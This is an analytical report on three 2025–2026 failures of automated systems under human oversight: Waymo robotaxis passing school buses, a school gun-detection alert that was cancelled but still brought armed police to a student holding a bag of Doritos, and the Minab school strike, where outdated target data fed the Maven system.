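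Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company explained it to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature keeps Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

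This resembles Leveson's chemical reactor, where every part did what its designers intended. Getting out of a bus's way and stopping for a bus are both sensible rules, and the first had caused no known trouble of this kind until Waymo changed the predictions. But Waymo tested and released the combination, so even under this explanation, people failed to catch the conflict before the software reached the road.

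On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to correct the fault without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formality because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them.

Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, which fits its account well. But Austin's school police had cited its cars 20 times by 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, so the recall report leaves eight citations unexplained. The dates of other violations are also hard to reconcile with Waymo's account. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count of violations starts in the first week of classes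 in August and Atlanta's starts in May, when the cars cannot have been running the August software.

### Violations after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the Austin district told NHTSA about five violations in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. These are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Children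 were visible in seven of the 22 videos the district had by then.

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months. By early December 2026 the board had issued only a preliminary report, so there is no official probable cause yet.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. A recall query starts an inquiry and can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

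Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total is confidential. That total is hard to reconcile with Austin's public figures. The district had documented 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and only five more by mid-January. NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents that the district did not, or left out many that the district counted.

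Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

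### Whether to keep driving during school runs

Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, demanded on 20 November that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the demand (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, 2025). The district repeated its request in January, and Atlanta's schools made a similar one.

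The district argued that children should not be put at risk while Waymo worked on a fix. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because one person rarely encounters a stopped school bus, while Waymo's cars encounter them every day. But Waymo's mistakes are more worrying in one respect, because a fault in the shared software affects every car that runs it until the company finds and corrects it.

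Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered that there had been no collisions and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The company also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If that is right, a halt might have caused more injuries than it prevented, because some passengers would have ridden in cars driven by people instead.

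A low overall crash rate does not show that Waymo's cars stop for school buses more reliably than people do. That comparison requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and Peña gave only a rough number of encounters, "thousands" a week across the country. Koopman's rough estimate was that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. In Austin, the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and Waymo's 24 were about one in 300 of these. Waymo was therefore doing better than average only if its cars made up more than that share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and neither side said what proportion they made up.

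The absence of collisions is not very reassuring either, because 24 illegal passes is a small sample. If one illegal pass in 50 hit a child, there would still be about a 60% chance of no collisions in 24 passes.

Koopman suggests that, short of a halt, Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Either would have addressed much of the district's concern while keeping the service running, which makes Waymo's refusal harder to defend unless it did something similar without announcing it. In Leveson's terms, the district had excellent feedback from its cameras but no authority over the cars, while Waymo had that authority and judged the risk of its own product.

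### The question on 12 January 2026

Eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus in a way that the fault behind the recall does not obviously explain. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider between the two directions. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

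1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

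The car had correctly stopped before anyone assisted it. If it had stayed stopped until the bus folded its stop arms, there would have been no violation.

### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer or brake. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the driverless-truck company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher monitors a whole flight and Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car.

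Waymo described how agents help its cars in its reply to Markey. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed by itself. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent answers, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team deals with collisions and the police.

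Agents are therefore not on the loop, because nobody is watching the car and waiting to step in. They are not strictly in the loop either. Waymo told Markey that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and can reject an answer. On 12 January, however, the car drove on after the agent answered, as the answer implied it should.

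Neither Waymo's reply nor the NTSB's preliminary report describes what the agent saw. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that its staff can see and hear what the vehicle's system does, and can see what it intends to do. For Waymo, it matters whether the agent had live video or a still image, how large the bus appeared and whether the stop arms were in view. A still image taken from in front of a bus might also show one of the flashing lights while it was dark.

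Waymo has disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. They need a driving licence and a clean record, and they must pass drug and colour-blindness tests. Training includes lectures, watching experienced agents, simulations made from recorded events and supervised work on live requests. Agents must pass a test for each type of request, and they recertify every six months. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours.

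The ratio of agents to cars is a poor measure of workload unless we know how often cars send requests for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number would not show how well its software performs.

Waymo logs every exchange, checks a sample of answers for quality, and scores agents on correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. In 2025 the auditing company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. These checks can improve later answers, but Waymo describes no step where a second person confirms an answer before the car uses it. Instead, it relies on the car to reject bad advice, and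 Markey's office reasonably treats the Austin incident as evidence against doing so.

In his report, Markey also criticises Waymo for using agents abroad without US driving licences, and asks whether a slow connection played a part in Austin. The concern about agents abroad may be valid in general, but it did not apply on 12 January because the agent was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 0.15 seconds each way and the stop arms were still out after the agent had answered.

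Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and his office says he is working on legislation. The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, whereas Britain has passed a law to license the operators of driverless vehicles.

### Defect, slip or bad question

A software defect could still partly explain what happened on 12 January. The car requested help in daylight, with lights flashing and stop arms extended, when the situation should have been clear. Waymo's software may have been poor at recognising the signals, and the company told Fox 7 Austin that it had been collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". But the request does not prove that the software was unsure, since Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed without help. If recognition was the problem, it was a different fault from the one behind Waymo's recall, which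 made cars drive off because the software calculated that they were in the way.

Another explanation is that the agent made a mistake. The answer was wrong, and the question did not seem difficult. However, the agent also risks becoming a moral crumple zone, because the agent's decision is the only human decision inside Waymo that the NTSB's account includes. It omits the people who wrote the question, chose the images and decided what the car should do after a "No". One person's mistake also cannot explain the December violations, unless agents gave wrong answers then too.

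The question looks poorly designed, judging by the public evidence. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so an agent's "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. The traffic may also have misled the agent, since a bus that several cars have just passed looks as if its signals are off. Waymo also scores agents on handling time, which could encourage them to answer before they are sure.

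A car that waits unnecessarily delays some traffic, but a car that leaves too early may hit a child. A cautious design would therefore require stronger evidence to leave than to stay. For example, Waymo could keep the car in place after one agent's "Yes" but require "No" from two agents before it moves. This would help less if both agents saw the same poor image.

Such a rule would be needed even if agents were careful. If Waymo's cars send this question to agents 1,000 times a week and agents answer correctly 99.9% of the time, one car a week would still receive a wrong answer. If a wrong "No" is enough to release the car, the company has accepted the resulting violations, whether or not it has calculated their rate.

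Investigators could distinguish the explanations with records that Waymo should have, and with a fairly simple experiment.

| Evidence | If software was at fault | If the agent slipped | If the question was badly designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the car's log with "Yes" as the answer | Car drives on anyway | Car stays | Car stays |
| Other certified agents' answers to the same images | Little bearing | Nearly all say "Yes" | Many say "No" |
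| The agent's earlier answers to similar questions | Little bearing | More errors than colleagues, or one isolated error | About as many errors as colleagues |
| Requests made before the other violations | Few wrong answers | Few wrong answers, or mostly this agent's | Wrong answers from many agents |

The rerun would also show whether the exchange was a real query, as Chiodo and colleagues use the term. If answering "Yes" would have kept the car in place, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1 on the Chockler–Halpern measure. Whoever allowed a single "No" to release the car also has a degree of 1 if a stricter rule would have kept it there.

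The violations may have had more than one cause. The recalled fault probably accounts for many of those in the autumn of 2025, but public evidence links the 12 January violation to a wrong answer from a remote agent, and there is almost no public evidence about what caused the December violations. When Markey asked Waymo to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, Waymo declined, calling the information commercially confidential. The public therefore probably won't learn how often agents have given wrong answers about school buses unless the NTSB or NHTSA publishes that information.

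## A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, 2025

Staff at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an AI system's gun alert and cancelled it, but armed police still came. The reviewers were right, unlike the remote agent in Austin who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, analysed footage from the school's security cameras and flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that he had finished the crisps and put the bag in his pocket when officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. The four students allege that officers also handcuffed and searched his friends,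 and made them kneel.

Most of the following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police. The dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
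| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

### Who was supposed to decide

An alert passes through two human checks. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that when the software rates a possible gun above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image first. If they think it could be a gun, they forward it to the school district. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, the department calls the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

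This formally puts a human in the loop, because police should not respond until someone in the department has approved the alert, but people could bypass that approval. According to the complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's staff approved an alert, before the district's own safety staff had made a decision. An investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Banner reported in November 2025. Any of them could have called for help while the department was still looking at the picture.

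The system automatically sent the cancellation to the same people. It apparently had no way to reach anyone else, such as a dispatcher at the precinct or an officer already driving to the school.

### How the cancellation got lost

Omnilert's staff approved the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman said. He blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General gave more weight to the position of Allen's hand, which was near the hip with something extending slightly beyond the fingers. The software's false alarm was approved at the first human check and identified as false at the second, within two minutes.

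The principal, Kate Smith, received the alert as a text message. She followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the separate text that cancelled the alert. Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

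The students allege that Smith sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the precinct. A screenshot preserves the picture but doesn't show any later change in the alert's status. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of Ars Technica's coverage, her message mentioned that the object "might not" be a weapon. That doubt seems not to have reached the first officer, who arrived six minutes later expecting someone with a weapon.

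The complaint also says that when the school's officer told Smith the object was only a bag of crisps, her reply included "thanks for checking". Smith may have been relying on the police to find out what the object was, while the police may have been relying on the school to have checked before reporting it. That would explain how a doubtful picture led police to draw their guns, but this reading rests on a few words in a text message.

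### Testing each step

Several steps pass the but-for test. If the software had ignored the bag, or Omnilert's staff had rejected the image, the principal would not have received an alert. She would almost certainly not have called anyone if she had noticed the cancellation, or if the district had sent alerts only to its safety staff. The department's review is the one step that clearly did not contribute, because police would have come sooner if its staff had not cancelled the alert.

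The police could also have prevented the confrontation. According to the complaint, one of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant, so a call from the precinct to the sergeant would probably have been enough. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, says all the officers had photos of Allen holding the bag. A closer look might also have helped, but this is less certain. Allen, who saw the image afterwards, said it looked like a bag of chips, but Omnilert's spokesman said most people would still take it for a gun. Omnilert has declined to release the image, so the public cannot judge.

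Sending alerts to fewer people would do more to prevent a repeat than improving the software. Better software might not have flagged this bag, but with thousands of alerts since 2023, another false one would eventually have reached a worried principal. A shorter recipient list would keep all false alerts from reaching principals this way, and the district could make that change without waiting for better AI.

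Some of the criticism of Smith is fair, though she doesn't seem to be responsible for most of what happened. The school system expects administrators to work directly with the central safety office. Thirteen minutes after the alert, the police still hadn't responded, which was also a hint that someone had cancelled it. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Lon Engel, another of the students' lawyers, goes further and says Smith overrode the cancellation. She would have had to know about the cancellation to override it, and the Inspector General found that she hadn't seen it, though this finding seems to depend largely on her own account.

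The procedure was unclear even to the school system's spokeswoman, who first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, then corrected this later that week. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance logs. UA.News reports that Smith had received no Omnilert training. It also seems unrealistic to expect a principal to treat a picture of an apparent gun at her school as background information. In Leveson's terms, Smith was responsible for the students' safety, but the feedback she needed arrived in a form that was easy to miss. Similarly, warnings reportedly did not reach the people making the decisions before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

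### Whether the system worked

Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed", and that its involvement ended when the district marked the alert as resolved. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program had done what it was supposed to do. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, she said it was meant to send an alert so that humans could look.

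This is a reasonable defence of the software, which has to flag doubtful objects to catch real guns. It's a weaker defence of Omnilert's whole product, which also included the messages, and the principal missed one of them. Omnilert's staff could reasonably pass on an uncertain picture if only a second reviewer would see it, but this picture also went to people who had not been asked to review it and could call the police.

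Baltimore County Police said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. That information was wrong, and members of the department had received both the alert and its cancellation. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said there had been no threat to justify pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old.

Davis also suspects racial bias, since Allen and his friends are Black. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. This does not rule out bias, because image software can make more errors for one group without using race as an input, for example if it distinguishes dark objects from darker hands less reliably. Testing for that would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups, and the press accounts of the investigation mention no such comparison. Comparing rates would also not answer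 Davis's other question, whether the principal would have reported white students.

Two county councilmen, Julian Jones and Izzy Patoka, called for a review. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points", an idea close to Reason's Swiss cheese model. After reviewing the incident with the schools and police, Jones commended both for their response and said they had shown him cases where Omnilert had helped prevent harm. The schools and police have not published those cases.

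### Why almost every alert is false

The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts have required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes the other 99% as false positives. That may be slightly too strong, because a realistic toy gun might not require police either. But most alerts would probably be false even if the software were very accurate, because guns are rarely in view of a school camera.

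Suppose a district's cameras film 100,000 people holding harmless objects every school day, and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, or ten a day. Suppose also that someone displays a real gun once every 100 school days, and the software detects nine out of ten such guns. Over 1,000 school days, it will send 10,000 false alerts and nine true ones. Fewer than one alert in 1,000 will be real, even though the software correctly ignores 99.99% of the harmless objects.

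The district could raise the threshold, so that the software flags only the most gun-like objects. With made-up but plausible figures, the trade-off might look like this:

| Threshold | False alerts in 1,000 school days | Guns detected out of 10 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| High | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

The higher threshold removes nine in ten false alerts, but it misses four guns instead of one, and more than 99% of alerts are still false. The ten false alerts a day are close to Engel's figure of 12 for Baltimore County.

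The students allege that the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Anyone who saw that figure might have thought there was a 90% chance of a gun. If the rating was typical of the district's alerts, the chance was below 1%. A principal who knew this would have had good reason to wait for the safety office.

Baltimore City, a separate school district, has even more false alarms from a different product, the Evolv scanners at the entrances to 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reported in January 2026 that about 14,000 people pass through the scanners each morning and roughly 30% set them off, or about 4,200 alerts a day. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. These false alarms are tedious but tolerable as long as each one leads only to a quick look at someone's laptop or drink.

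The best threshold for flagging a possible gun depends on the harm false alarms do as well as the harm of missing a real gun. Omnilert argues that its software should flag anything that could be a gun, because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. A false alarm takes up only a minute or two if a reviewer dismisses it, but the one at Kenwood led to four teenagers being held at gunpoint. Omnilert and the district therefore can't choose a sensible threshold without considering who receives the alerts and what they are likely to do.

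In January 2025, the same company's system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, CBS News reported. A lower threshold may not have helped, because the software looks for guns that a camera can see. Human reviewers could not have caught the gun either if the software sent them no alert. The check that caught the Kenwood error works only on false alarms, so a district that judges its system by how well staff dismiss them will not learn about the guns it misses.

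### Retraining and a lawsuit

The district and police initially responded with training. The district promised to cover Omnilert messages in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to the head of school safety or the executive director of schools. Police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedures. Their joint statement does not explain those procedures, so it's unclear whether Kenwood's officer broke them by calling the precinct.

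The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

The district had another alarm that same month, on 7 November, when Parkville High School moved students after an AI system reported a possible gun and police found no threat, according to a news report listed by the AI Incident Database. The incident is weak evidence about the retraining because it is unclear from the report whether reviewers had approved the alert.

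Changing who receives alerts seems more promising than reminding people to ignore them. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and reported no false positives in the district. He also said the system had flagged students with toy weapons, so he seems to count an alarm as a false positive only if it got past his team. Charles County is smaller than Baltimore County, which makes a central team easier to run.

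Adding another reviewer would be less reliable. VOLT AI, an Omnilert competitor that Maryland's Montgomery County agreed to test in 2026, has a person confirm each threat before alerting the school or emergency services. Its founder said in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he did not believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his system. But Omnilert's staff had also reviewed the Kenwood image and approved it.

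On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. Their claims include unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence, and no court has ruled on them. One defendant, the executive director of school safety, was among those who correctly cancelled the alert. He was probably sued over his wider role, since the students also allege that school officials failed to put adequate procedures in place.

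The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them. By then Omnilert had softened its position, apologising to the students and saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district told TMZ that it still used Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The district has not said publicly how many people now receive each alert.

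## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had prepared that day's targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. Reviewers at Kenwood spotted the software's mistake within two minutes, but at Minab the software and the people who reviewed the target apparently relied on the same outdated record, which listed the school as a military site.

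### What the evidence is

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Trump administration at first blamed Iran. Still, the evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site.

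The evidence about why the strike happened is weaker, because most of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September 2026, citing more than two dozen current and former officials, including people involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The Free Press Journal summarises it at length. CNN and several newspapers had already reported parts of the story, but some of these outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their reports may not confirm each other independently. Officials also have reasons to prefer an explanation that blames another office. Commercial satellite images are better evidence in this respect, since anyone can check them. A UN fact-finding mission published a separate report on 17 September.

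The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report to Centcom in April (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

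The number of dead is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but nobody has published a final count. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission put the death toll from two strikes that day at 178 or more, including 22 people at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 at the school.

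| Deaths at the school | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|
| 156, including 120 children | O'Connor |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | The Free Press Journal |
| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media, in Gulf News |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, in Cohen |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch |

### How the school stayed on the target list

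The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. For that reason the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the building a legitimate military target, according to Just Security. Satellite images show that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, and that by 2018 the school had bright paint, a football field and areas for assemblies. The military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

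An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and federal auditors criticised the system in 2020. In Leveson's terms, the military had the feedback it needed but no channel to carry it to the people in control.

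A wrong entry on a target list can go uncorrected for years. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists add possible targets long in advance, and that these may not be checked again until commanders consider a strike. The review just before an attack therefore matters a great deal, and in February 2026 it was rushed.

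Diplomatic talks with Iran had collapsed, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. According to The New Indian Express, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

Maven made this pace possible. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list, including judging whether each target suited the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this took minutes, Zee News reports. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI had compressed processes of hours or days into seconds. These figures describe tasks such as drawing up lists and do not show that anyone had previously spent hours verifying each building.

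The military calls the sequence from intelligence to weapon the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all take part in it. Bloomberg's sources said the people who handled the Minab site remained highly confident that it was an IRGC facility.

At least three other checks might have corrected them:

- **Alerts about old intelligence.** CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".
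- **Target vetting.** This optional procedure tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it for these targets.
- **A civilian-harm review.** Specialists map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one.

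Centcom could omit or override all three, although they were the checks most likely to bring in new information about the site. The reviews that did take place mostly repeated the information in the database.

This explains how so many people could approve the same mistake. Suppose four reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrong target in 10,000 will get past all four. But if they all rely on the same database entry, a mistake in that entry will get past all of them, and adding a fifth reviewer who reads the same entry will not help.

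The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from around 2019 should show the fence, the paint and the football field, which had been visible for at least a year by then. Either the images were older than reported and the military had failed to obtain current data, or they showed signs of a school and the staff missed them.

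### Bad data, AI, haste or staff cuts

Officials first blamed the data and the people who maintained it. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was probably an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed human error, by the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.

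The strike clearly would not have happened without the wrong label, since nobody had another known reason to bomb a school. But the military had known for years that its target data were often old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some were 10 or 20 years old. Bad data therefore explain why the school was on the target list better than they explain why nobody checked it before firing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

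Those who blame AI argue either that the software made an error or that people checked less because they had it. There is no public evidence for the first claim. Bloomberg's sources said the second was true of some Centcom staff. The officials' denial in March seems to have addressed the first claim, so it does little to rebut the second.

AI could also have contributed without any malfunction or misplaced trust. If Centcom needed Maven to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days, then without it Centcom would have had to attack fewer sites on the first day or start later. Either might have spared the school that morning, but perhaps not for long. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month or so, and the school would have stayed on the list until somebody corrected the entry.

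Reports also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows what part, if any, Claude had in choosing the school. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Klare writes that Maven as a whole identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

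If CNN's sources are right, command pressure seems to best explain why no one corrected the error in the final days. An analyst who trusts a database entry may not know that it is out of date, but the commanders had received warnings about the age of the intelligence and had the authority to delay. Law professor Adil Haque, quoted in Common Dreams, called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable" because the intelligence on many targets was more than a decade old.

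In the commanders' defence, the alerts may not have been very informative. If much of the list was old, the platform would have flagged hundreds of targets without showing which few were wrong. Gun alerts have a similar problem, since most concern harmless objects. But an alert about stale intelligence is correct whenever the intelligence is old, and the right response is to look again. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. They might still have managed a quicker check. If one analyst could compare a target with a recent satellite image in half an hour, which is a guess, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. Even if each check took several times longer, the delay would be a matter of days, and the analysts could have started with the oldest entries in built-up areas.

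The need for speed can justify less checking when a target is about to open fire. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing", especially in operations that a country launches by choice. The United States had largely set its own deadline, so lack of time is a better excuse for the junior staff who had to meet it than for the people who imposed it.

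The effect of the staffing cuts is harder to assess. Ten specialists would have had more than 100 targets each, so even the old team might not have reached Minab in time. But mapping schools near military sites was one of their main tasks, and they would probably have examined a school beside a naval base early. The cuts also removed people whose job was to object. ProPublica reports that a former adviser named Bryant believed the military was finally getting serious about civilian harm before the safeguards loosened.

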